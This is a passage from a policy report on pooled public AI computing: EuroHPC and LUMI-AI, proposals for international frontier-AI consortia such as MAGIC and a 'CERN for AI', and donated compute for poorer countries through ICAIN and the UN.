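National quotas show roughly how much computing these procedures allocate. In 2024, CÉCI, a group of French-speaking Belgian universities that share computers, advertised up to 500,000 GPU-hours per project from the Belgian share, for use within a year. The whole University of Southern Denmark had 57,000 GPU-hours on LUMI for the first half of 2026, according to SDU eScience's *DeiC Interactive HPC/UCloud*. That is equivalent to about 13 GPUs running continuously.

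The accounting is better than in the COVID-19 consortium. Every year each host must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how much time its users received. The board also monitors the EU's share by country and type of user. These rules cover costs and hours, not the content of the work.

### AI factories

Peer review and fixed deadlines work poorly for AI companies. The 2024 amendment (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) let EuroHPC create a new access route for AI start-ups and researchers. It also let EuroHPC appoint existing host sites as AI factories if their machines could train large general-purpose models.

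An AI factory combines a supercomputer with people who help companies and researchers use it. LUMI's AI factory has provided computing time and services to small companies since April 2025, with a focus on manufacturing, health and communications technology. The joint undertaking's own announcement lists 19 AI factories across Europe (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Another 13 countries or regions have "antennas", which connect local users to factories elsewhere. Belgium's antenna has 23 partners and includes better network connections to LUMI and to JUPITER in Germany, according to Belnet's *AI Factory Antenna connects Belgian organisations to European AI infrastructure*.

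The scheme includes nineteen factories, but by the end of August 2026 EuroHPC had signed contracts for only six new AI-optimised supercomputers. LUMI's factory was still relying on a computer that Europe had ordered in 2020.

### The LUMI-AI contract

The sixth of those contracts is for LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI. On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC announced that the French company Bull would build it in Kajaani for €387.8 million, including installation and maintenance. EuroHPC will own the machine and pay half the cost, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland will pay the rest. This was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised it (Kelly 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*).

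Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland belong to the LUMI consortium but not to the new one. Several have alternatives. EuroHPC has approved an AI factory in the Netherlands, Sweden has its own EuroHPC machine, Arrhenius, and Switzerland has Alps. The joint purchase in 2019 evidently did not commit them to the next one, and a consortium that lasts for only one generation of hardware has to recruit members again for the next.

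Norway's payment shows that countries still receive a share of the machine roughly in proportion to what they contribute. *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), from the national supercomputing company Sigma2, gives the country's contribution as €20.4 million towards a budget of more than €612 million, or about 3.3%. Norway will receive just over 3% of the machine. The budget is larger than Bull's contract because it covers the whole LUMI AI Factory. Norway had about 2% of the first LUMI, by Sigma2's earlier estimate. Its new share alone will provide more computing power than Olivia, the most powerful supercomputer in Norway.

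Finland is again by far the largest national contributor. *LUMI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, puts Finland's commitment to a new top-level machine at up to €250 million. If Finland spends all of that on the LUMI AI Factory, it will cover about four-fifths of the states' half of the cost. Finland gets to host the machine and holds most of the states' votes on decisions about it, while the other five countries get a cheap share of a large machine.

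### What EuroHPC has produced

By November 2026 EuroHPC had bought twelve supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), all those in operation appeared in that month's TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year using results submitted by their owners. JUPITER came fifth. It was Europe's first exascale computer, able to perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. A second, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027.

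LUMI has also helped produce language models. Kimmo Koski, the managing director of CSC, named two of them in LUMI's *World's most powerful supercomputers support UN SDGs and global sustainability*: Poro 34B, built mainly for Finnish and English, and OLMo, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. An American institute has therefore benefited from a machine that European taxpayers bought, although anyone can use the published model.

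Neither was close to the frontier. Poro has 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model of Poro's size trained on a trillion tokens would therefore need about 2×10²³ operations (FLOP), one fiftieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Finnish has few speakers, which weakens the commercial case for a Finnish model of this kind, so public compute may well have made a difference.

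An interim evaluation for the Commission judged EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building supercomputing infrastructure and giving European users access to it, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The Commission holds half the votes in EuroHPC, so it had an interest in the result, but the machines and their rankings support the finding on infrastructure. It is harder to tell whether the computing time has gone to companies and researchers who could not have bought it elsewhere, because rankings don't measure that.

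### Slow purchases in a fast market

LUMI was about two years late. The 2019 plan was to begin production in the last quarter of 2020. By the autumn of 2020 the installation date had moved to mid-2021, and LUMI became generally available in December 2022, according to SwissCore's *LUMI*.

LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, is not moving much faster. EuroHPC selected Finland as a site in December 2024, called for tenders in May 2025, announced the contract fifteen months later, and expects users to have access in the second half of 2027. LUMI-AI will have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, but if world AI capacity keeps growing at the 3.3-fold annual rate that Emberson measured, it will have grown about twentyfold between the choice of site and the earliest opening date.

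Buying later means getting newer chips. LUMI-AI will use a generation of AMD processors that EuroHPC could not have installed in 2024, and LUMI's users have a working machine in the meantime. Public tenders also protect taxpayers, and six governments and the EU have to find the money before anyone can sign. These are fair reasons for delay when buying a scientific instrument that will run for five years or more, but they are less persuasive for a start-up whose competitors can rent chips today.

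### Machines for simulation or for AI

EuroHPC's first machines had to serve climate scientists, engineers and drug researchers as well as AI developers. Simulations need very precise arithmetic, while AI models can usually tolerate less precision. The TOP500 ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic, so a high rank is weak evidence that a machine is good for AI.

LUMI-AI will have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but less than twice its simulation capacity because, according to LUMI's announcement of the contract, new GPUs have improved far more at AI work than at simulation. AI companies tend to want different software and stronger separation between users' data than academic centres traditionally offer.

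Poro and OLMo show that LUMI was usable for AI despite the complaint, and the new LUMI-AI design addresses much of it. Many users with confidential data can share the machine while their work is kept separate, and their software can connect to it directly. Simulation scientists may soon have reason to complain instead, because EuroHPC designed LUMI-AI primarily for start-ups and small companies, and researchers who need high-precision arithmetic will get a comparatively modest improvement for the money.

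### European machines with American chips

The regulation lists Europe's "strategic autonomy" among EuroHPC's aims, but most of the machines' AI computation runs on American chips. JUPITER uses Nvidia GPUs. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built LUMI with AMD chips, and LUMI-AI's processors will also all come from AMD, according to Techzine's *Bull to build €387.8M LUMI-AI supercomputer in Finland*. Europe's contribution to other parts of the machines is growing. Bull will build LUMI-AI and supply its internal network, Nokia will supply data-centre networking, and JUPITER's design includes a general-purpose processor from the French company SiPearl, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*.

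Hildegunn Vada, who runs Sigma2, argues that Norway needs "computing power that sits in Europe and follows European rules", and calls this digital sovereignty in practice. Owning the machine does let Europeans decide who uses it and which law protects the data. But the United States could still refuse to export spare parts for it or chips for its successor, and Europe has no equivalent GPU. Buying from both AMD and Nvidia gives some protection against one company's prices or shortages, but not against US export restrictions that cover both.

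### Users without a vote

The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations, and identified eight principles that these systems tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles to AI and includes EuroHPC among the efforts to pool public compute. One principle is that most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. In Garrido-Merchán's view, this most sharply separates a commons from a company, where the owners set the rules, or from a regulator, which works by statute.

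EuroHPC does poorly on this principle. The Commission and the states hold all the votes, including those on the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time. The private members and the chairs of the science and industry advisory groups can attend board meetings, but only as observers. A researcher or start-up that finds the rules unworkable can complain to an advisory group or a national ministry, but has no vote.

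One reason for this arrangement is that taxpayers fund the machines, and governments answer to all of them, including the great majority who will never use a supercomputer. Another is that users with votes would be deciding on rules that determined their own allocations, and established laboratories would probably organise themselves better than newcomers. Sweden used foreign reviewers because of a similar worry about conflicts of interest.

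Users' institutions have more influence over the national shares. When Sweden joined LUMI, the body that allocated Sweden's time was a consortium of the country's ten largest universities, which also helped to fund it. Several of the organisations representing countries in the LUMI consortium are themselves universities or academic computing centres, so academic users have a say through their employers. The small AI companies that the AI factories are meant to serve are the newest users and have the least say in the rules, because they have no such institution to represent them.

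## Proposals for a consortium to govern frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

EuroHPC can refuse a company computing time, but it has no authority over a company that owns a data centre. From 2023, researchers and think tanks proposed international bodies that could regulate such companies. Some would limit who may train the largest models, others would train such models jointly, and a few would do both. Under most of the proposals, states would accept limits on AI development in return for chips or models. No government has created any of these bodies in the form proposed.

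### One permitted laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would forbid everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

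The moratorium's ceiling on training compute was low even in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had already been trained with well over that amount. A single large grant from the Swiss AI Initiative, at about 7×10²³ FLOP, would come close to the ceiling. The moratorium would therefore constrain publicly funded universities as well as the biggest companies.

Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would later track AI chips in a directory. States outside the treaty, and members that broke it, would lose access to advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

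Any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might champion the project and mention Singapore as a possible site. Staff would undergo background checks, work on computers cut off from the internet, and could be imprisoned for leaking secrets. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them to be easier to understand and control, and build stronger ones only after proving the existing ones safe. Members would share the scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, and later any profits.

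Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to their proposal, but they suggest a first step. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would each impose a moratorium at home, then combine these moratoriums in a treaty.

### Sharing models and safety research

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, a group of academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were more cautious in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Two of the institutions they examined would give members AI models or computing power.

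The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments, companies and charities that buys, funds or develops advanced AI for countries that could not otherwise get it. One precedent is Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership as a reward to states that regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. The Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. It could also use its own models defensively, for example to repair security holes in critical infrastructure.

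The proposed AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would give them a large amount of compute and access to companies' models. The US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later. Members might get cheap licences for commercially valuable inventions, and safety findings would be public.

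Neither institution could stop anyone from training a model. Ho and colleagues leave enforcement to a separate standards body, which might make access to computing resources conditional on taking part.

### A register of large clusters

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency. The paper proposed that the G7 governments found an International Compute Governance Consortium and open it to every country. Member states would govern the consortium together, and it would start by collecting information.

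Anyone with a large computing cluster in a member state would report its location and capacity, and any later transfer, to a Global Compute Registry. Owners would also verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and disclose what kind of work those customers were doing. An impact assessment would set the thresholds above which a training run counts as high-risk, and would examine the clusters' carbon footprint and the effect of unequal access on poorer regions.

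The consortium's data would at first inform voluntary standards, and might later help another organisation keep compute away from dangerous users. The consortium itself would not own or allocate compute. The proposal specifies no penalty for hiding a cluster. Members would gain little beyond information and a say in the standards. That is a weak incentive for China, whose participation the think tank considers necessary.

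### The versions of a "CERN for AI"

"CERN for AI" is a label for several different proposals. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the idea to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, who wanted a well-funded international collaboration that would share its results globally. CERN, the physics laboratory, is a better model for sharing expensive machines than for governing their use, since, as Chatham House points out, it has historically concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards.

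The European version is mainly a plan to build frontier models. *CERN for AI*, published in September 2024 by the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations under its earlier name, argued that the necessary investment was too large for any single European government or company. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then set out a detailed design for an organisation. They rejected simply expanding the AI factories, which they thought lacked the scale, research strategy and governance for frontier work.

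The proposed institution would be a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC. Its first members would be the EU and associated European countries, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National representatives would sit on the board, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. Two expert boards would advise the representatives, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. Governments would stay out of daily management.

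It would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The annual cost would be at least ten times EuroHPC's average annual budget, but the total would be only about the same as the estimated cost of the New Carlisle data centre.

Some of the research would take place at universities and companies across Europe, so that many members could host projects. The most sensitive work would happen at a central, secure site. The institution would publish its early models openly. As models became more dangerous, it would license them to qualified firms. It would eventually keep the riskiest ones on its own machines, where customers could use them only by sending requests.

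Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, proposed testing parts of a CERN for AI more cheaply at EuroHPC's AI factories. They cited estimates of €35–120 billion for the full project. They wrote for ORCG, an organisation that advises Spanish-speaking countries on global catastrophic risks.

They did not expect the pilot to train frontier models. JUPITER, then under construction, was due to have 24,000 AI chips, while Elon Musk's xAI was already running a cluster of 100,000. The access route for AI projects offered at most 20% of a machine's time. The best-funded European developers also had other suppliers; the French company Mistral, for example, had Microsoft.

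The pilot would instead support safety research, independent testing of models, and neglected applications in fields such as healthcare. EuroHPC would have to change its rules to allow this. The smallest grant that Bas and Acelas found was 7,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 28,000 GPU-hours. Researchers at Stanford needed only 24 GPU-hours for the final training of Alpaca, a well-known academic model, though a whole project takes far more computing time than that final run.

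Bas and Acelas suggested a minimum of around 200 node-hours. They also wanted EuroHPC to drop a rule limiting users of the AI route to using 10% of their grant to run finished models, because independent testers mostly study finished models. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, would get its own computing budget to pass on to outside evaluators.

### Chips for safeguards, and an allied project

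*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposal on the rules that govern nuclear energy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not export nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply this rule to the newest AI chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance, and members would refuse to sell large numbers of these chips to any state that did not comply. A state could regain its supply by complying.

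The agreement could begin as a registry with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and on-chip security features would follow, and the link to safety standards would come last. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively, because they control the supply chain.

Belfield also proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models. Versions of this idea are often called "CERN for AI" too, but Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with contributions from its allies. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

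The partners would buy one generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train a model on it. If this went well, they would pay for a larger cluster. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership, and this would draw in the remaining private projects. Participating countries would get access to the models online or through licensed organisations that hold copies. The US government would probably make the decisions. Its allies could object or leave but would have no formal vote.

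The designs differ considerably in what they offer members and how they respond to cheating:

| Design | Members | Compute | Reason to join | Answer to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | One secure site, with a cap everywhere else | A share of discoveries and profits | Loss of chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments, companies and charities | Contracted from AI companies or developed jointly | Access to advanced models | Refusal of membership to risky states |
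| AI Safety Project | US, Britain, companies and civil society first | A large shared research facility | Research resources and inventions | Limits on access to models |
| International Compute Governance Consortium | Any state | None | Information and a say in standards | None specified |
| CERN for AI, 2025 design | European countries and trusted partners | A central site and smaller hubs | Models and research at home | Security tiers, but no power over outsiders |
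| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states first | None | Supply of the newest chips | An export ban until the state complies |
| Allied partnership | US, its allies and companies | Frontier clusters in the US | Shared costs and access to models | Monitoring of organisations that hold copies |

MAGIC and Belfield's proposals depend on four premises: frontier AI needs scarce compute, a coalition can control that compute, states will accept limits in return for access, and a joint body will be safer than rival projects. The other designs rely on only some of these. For example, a European laboratory could build good models without controlling anyone else's chips.

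### Frontier AI needs scarce compute

Belfield expected the largest training runs to keep growing until very few organisations could afford them. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times MAGIC's cap. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, but would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would have little trouble finding a data centre of that size.

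An AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone first achieves it. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Belfield gives the cost of training GPT-4 as $41 million. At that rate, another developer could match it four years later for about $400,000. A body that controlled only the largest training runs would delay the spread of a dangerous capability but might not prevent it.

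Hausenloy and colleagues reply that MAGIC should lower its cap as algorithms improve. But each reduction would prohibit more harmless work. A tenfold cut would outlaw a language model the size of Finland's Poro. Governments that might agree to restrict a few giant companies would then also have to restrict their own universities.

Belfield assumes that growth will continue, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. Grok 4's training run has since fallen within the range Belfield forecast for the 2025 generation, but Anthropic's smaller runs of 2026 show that enormous runs are no longer the only way to reach the frontier.

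Petropoulos and colleagues see an opportunity for a consortium because they think the richest developer won't necessarily win. They cite the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources. If they are right, a consortium will be able to reach the frontier more easily, but so will other developers, which will make the frontier harder to police.

### A coalition can control compute

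This premise rests mainly on the narrow supply chain. Belfield adds that AI chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations make them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. A state that left the Secure Chips Agreement could keep its old chips but would fall behind.

Restrictions also encourage smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and rival supply chains. Belfield responds that US-led export controls already create these incentives. Based on evidence from 2024, Belfield judged smuggling to be fairly small and Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away. This is a reasonable defence of adding conditions to existing controls, but it is less reassuring about how long those controls will work, particularly if cheaper training makes older chips useful for longer.

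A more immediate difficulty is that MAGIC relies on cloud companies to stop their customers from exceeding the cap, and the biggest cloud companies also develop AI. Hausenloy and colleagues note that nearly all AI developers work with a cloud company and that these companies already track large jobs. But a government could hardly depend on a company like Google to report its own violations, so it would need inspectors or technical means of checking.

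Chip controls also do little to contain a finished model, because a thief can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of security for AI companies. At the third, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff, but according to Belfield, no AI company had reached that level in 2024. This is a good reason for the guarded facilities in MAGIC and the allied partnership. A registry or export ban would need similar security at every company that holds a powerful model.

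### States will accept control in return for access

The limits matter most in countries with a lot of compute, but those countries gain the least from access. American companies can already train frontier models, so the US government would be giving up control in exchange for access the country has without a consortium.

Belfield gives several reasons why Washington might still want partners despite this objection. Allies could share costs that might reach hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars. They also have things the United States needs, including ASML's machines, TSMC's factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. If the United States excluded them, they might pool these resources in a rival project. An allied project would also make a surprise attack with AI harder, which might reassure adversaries.

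The point about cost has become less persuasive because private companies are paying for sites such as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, and can do so without giving foreign governments a share. American companies do depend on allied suppliers, but those suppliers currently sell to them for money. To gain a seat in a joint project instead, the suppliers' governments would have to threaten to stop the sales, at great cost to their own industries. Belfield admits that a project without the United States would be very much a second-best option, partly because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

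MAGIC would work best with China as a member, but Belfield considers a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. China would probably see both of Belfield's proposals as hostile. Belfield responds that export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That would be a better offer than China had in 2024, but China would still have to accept safeguards designed mainly by its rivals.

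Poorer countries might join more readily, but Ho and colleagues doubt that access to models alone would benefit them much. Many of these countries lack reliable infrastructure, trained people and local companies that could use a model. The Collaborative would have to pay for some of these as well, and Ho and colleagues question whether it would do more good than other development programmes.

Mid-sized economies could also seek access without offering control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that such countries, which it calls "bridge powers", pool computing, data and talent to build frontier models without the United States or China. They would concentrate on promising areas where they did not have to match the leaders' scale, and on industries that will pay for especially reliable AI. The Paris Peace Forum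 (2025), which also published the blueprint, puts the EU's share of world AI compute at just 5%. But *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the case on the OECD's AI policy site, says that most of the world's top researchers are outside the United States and China.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht reports having been sceptical of such plans because models slightly behind the frontier might be good enough, or deals with Washington might prove dependable. Leicht now finds that the evidence increasingly points the other way, and dismisses efforts that fall short of competing at the frontier as "sovereignty theatre". This strengthens the case for joint investment, but not for trading access for control. Countries that start a joint project because they distrust the United States are unlikely to let it decide which of them may buy chips.

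### A joint body is safer than rival projects

Companies that race one another have reason to cut corners on safety. A joint project with a clear lead could slow down without falling behind, and several governments would see the evidence before the project took a major risk. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding an arms race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and Belfield notes that researchers in the field disagree about them.

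The obvious danger is that the partnership would concentrate power. Belfield estimates that it might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. The remaining project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer its users an alternative. Belfield replies that rising costs have already concentrated power in a few companies, and that Congress, the courts and the allies would supervise the project.

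The allies would not be much of a check, however, because they could only be consulted or leave. A government that left in protest would lose its access to frontier AI. It might also be unable to build its own, because the partnership could by then be the only buyer of the newest chips. The CERN for AI design is better in this respect, since its members would have votes and its competitors would stay in business. MAGIC would have a legal monopoly, but Hausenloy and colleagues say little about how its members would make decisions.

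A single laboratory may also be worse at safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress, and suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. Ho and colleagues worry that their Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous systems. They suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

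### Safety research and broad access

Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that define it, to study how it works internally. Anyone with the weights can copy the model, so the risk of theft grows as a consortium admits more researchers and countries.

Ho and colleagues propose dividing up the information and giving outsiders access suited to their task. Outside testers can often just send a model questions, while people studying how models work internally could use older, less sensitive ones. This is a sensible compromise, but fewer outsiders would examine the inner workings of the newest models, whose risks are least understood. Bas and Acelas suggest that EuroHPC could eventually build a physically isolated cluster where outside researchers could work with the weights of frontier models. The cluster would need a security team able to resist very capable attackers.

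MAGIC would invite many countries to follow the moratorium but admit few people to its most advanced research. Its staff would vet findings before sharing them even with member states. The CERN for AI would restrict its models in stages as they became more dangerous.

These precautions make sense, but they weaken the bargain meant to attract members. Countries would receive less access as the models became more powerful, which is when they would want it most. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety. A government would have to give up the right to develop the technology itself, then trust the consortium to share those benefits.

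### What governments took up

European leaders adopted the CERN comparison. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would propose a European AI Research Council "where we can pool all of our resources" (The Next Web, 2024). Members of her new Commission were then assigned to set it up, according to Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, which criticized earlier versions for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia.

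The Commission announced a plan that resembled those earlier versions: RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, meant to help scientists use AI. The Centre for Future Generations told the Commission that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. Such a project would still need €30 billion, a secure laboratory and a frontier model.

Governments have cooperated on safety testing but have not built the AI Safety Project. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Belfield describes a network for exchanging information and developing common tests, with no large shared computing facility.

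The US executive order of 2023 required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. The Centre for Future Generations and Belfield both treated this requirement as a foundation for a compute registry, but it ended with the order in January 2025. No international registry has replaced it, although the EU's AI Act still requires developers to notify the Commission of models that exceed its threshold for training compute.

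The chip export controls were in place before Belfield's proposal, but an agreement to supply any country whose safety rules pass an international inspection is still only a proposal. So are MAGIC's single laboratory, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the allied training project.

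## Donated computing time for poorer countries: ICAIN and the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) began in 2024 to give projects in Africa and at the Red Cross access to European supercomputers. It is smaller and less ambitious than the bodies proposed for governing frontier AI, none of which has provided anyone with computing time. ICAIN's users are supposed to publish their results, but their governments don't have to accept limits on AI development in return. The United Nations has proposed a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity, including compute, in poorer countries. No contribution to the fund was publicly known by early December 2026.

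### How ICAIN works

The Swiss foreign ministry and six partners launched ICAIN at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Among the partners, the Swiss computing centre CSCS operates the Alps supercomputer and Finland's CSC operates LUMI. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL contribute mainly expertise, as does ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. The sixth partner, Data Science Africa, trains data scientists across the continent and supports non-profit research.

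Alexandre Fasel, a senior official at the ministry, argued that private companies held most of the capacity to build generative AI and would tend to develop products that made money quickly but that people in low-income countries could not afford. The founders also worried that developers in a few rich regions would ignore other people's languages and cultures when building models.

ICAIN owns no machines. According to ETH Zurich (2024), researchers propose their own projects and use only resources they could not otherwise get. ICAIN matches each project with a supercomputer and academic AI experts. Partners contribute machine time or specialist knowledge, and the founders hoped that companies, foundations and other research institutes would join them. The physics grid also runs on in-kind contributions, but its centres pledge a set amount every year. There are no such pledges in ETH Zurich's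 announcement, so an ICAIN project apparently depends on what a host can spare.

Restricting help to teams with no alternative is sensible, because some of the COVID-19 consortium's users would have found a machine anyway and their grants added little. But the rule is hard to enforce, because ICAIN would have to know what other computing time each applicant could have obtained.

African researchers already had some ways to get access to these machines, but they usually had to partner with European institutions. Data Science Africa is a founding member of ICAIN and announced that it would lead one of the pilots.

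### Weather, crops and the Red Cross

CSC's *ICAIN* lists three pilot projects, two of them about farming. One aims to improve weather prediction for sustainable agriculture in Africa. AI weather models learn from decades of past observations, so training them can take a lot of computing. In Swissinfo's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI*, Ciira Maina, who chairs Data Science Africa and teaches engineering at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya, called the extra compute "an exciting new ingredient" that allowed research on a larger scale.

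The second pilot is developing smartphone tools to detect plant disease early. Such tools typically use a model trained on labelled photographs to recognise diseased leaves. A model that runs on a phone must be small, so training it probably takes far less compute than training a weather model, but people still have to photograph and diagnose thousands of plants.

The third pilot is with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones. Its staff produce many case files and field notes, and it also uses satellite data. The ICRC hopes language models can interpret this constantly changing material and help it plan operations.

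Those files are extremely sensitive. Blaise Robert, who advises the ICRC on AI, told Swissinfo that people speak to the ICRC because they trust it to keep the conversation confidential. Robert also wanted to avoid depending on "certain actors" who could later cause trouble for its work. ICAIN was attractive because it let the ICRC keep complete control of its data. A commercial cloud company would answer to its own government and shareholders, even if it offered strong technical protection.

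This requirement is hard to reconcile with ICAIN's launch plan, which says projects must publish their outcomes and be transparent about their models and training data. The ICRC can't publish its case files, and publishing a model trained on them would also be risky because language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. It could publish its methods, or publish a model trained only on public documents and adapt a private copy to its own files. EuroHPC had a similar problem with start-ups and exempted their private innovation work from its open-science rules. ICAIN probably needs an exemption too if it wants more humanitarian organisations, or hospitals, to join.

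Swissinfo's article, from ICAIN's first year, says the pilots demonstrated the power of pooled resources, but it does not report that they improved any forecasts, detected any diseases or changed any humanitarian decisions. Neither the article nor the founders' descriptions of the pilots give the number of GPU-hours granted, so readers cannot judge ICAIN by the simplest measure of a consortium, the computing time that users received. Publishing the hours would take almost no effort, since supercomputing centres already count them to manage their queues.

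### The plan for an independent body

The founders planned to draft rules and secure funding in 2024, and to have ICAIN's organisation in place by 2025. The Swiss foreign ministry said it did not want to control the network. To avoid any suspicion of political interference, it planned an independent legal entity in Switzerland that would match projects with resources.

A legal entity could employ staff, receive donations and sign agreements with computing centres. It would also have to choose between applicants when computing time was short. The COVID-19 consortium operated without one because each host signed its own contract with the researcher and kept the final say. That worked for a temporary effort, but a permanent network run that way would leave African researchers dependent on the priorities of two European centres, even though one founder is an African organisation.

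It is unclear whether the planned entity exists. In an undated description, CSC wrote that full operation was planned "by early 2025", and the founders' descriptions of ICAIN include no budget or evaluation. ICAIN's known record consists of three pilots that started in 2024, and there is little public evidence of what has happened to them since.

Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, which campaigns on the social effects of AI, welcomed attempts to build alternatives to an industry dominated by a handful of companies, but wanted ICAIN to work on making AI more sustainable and just as well as finding more uses for it. This criticism is relevant to how ICAIN chooses projects, because a network that measures its success by the number of supercomputing projects it supports has little reason to tell an applicant that a simpler method would do.

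### What the UN advisory body asked for

In September 2024, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General praised ICAIN in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, as an example of sharing AI resources internationally. The panel also recommended a network for developing AI capacity and a global fund for AI. It wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least enough capacity to adapt models to local needs and join international projects.

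The panel found that no existing global fund had the size or mandate to do this. The UN's pooled development funds had trouble raising private money and had little expertise in AI. They also did not always pay recipients outside the UN system, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to equip a national university.

UN member states took up the idea cautiously. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that same month, they asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. The wording emphasised money from companies and philanthropists, and governments did not promise any of their own.

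### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres delivered his report on financing options in July 2025. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers, because a country with unreliable electricity needs different help from one that already has a national data centre, and investors are likely to treat the two differently.

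| Tier | Typical capacity | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Few experts, little data, unreliable power and internet, usually no AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute at universities or in government, early trials in health, education or farming | Domestic revenue, aid and philanthropy |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, some start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public–private partnerships |
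| 3, "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms, advanced cloud services, stable power | The same mix |
| 4, "AI developers" | Enough compute and skill to train large general-purpose models | Mainly private investment and loans |

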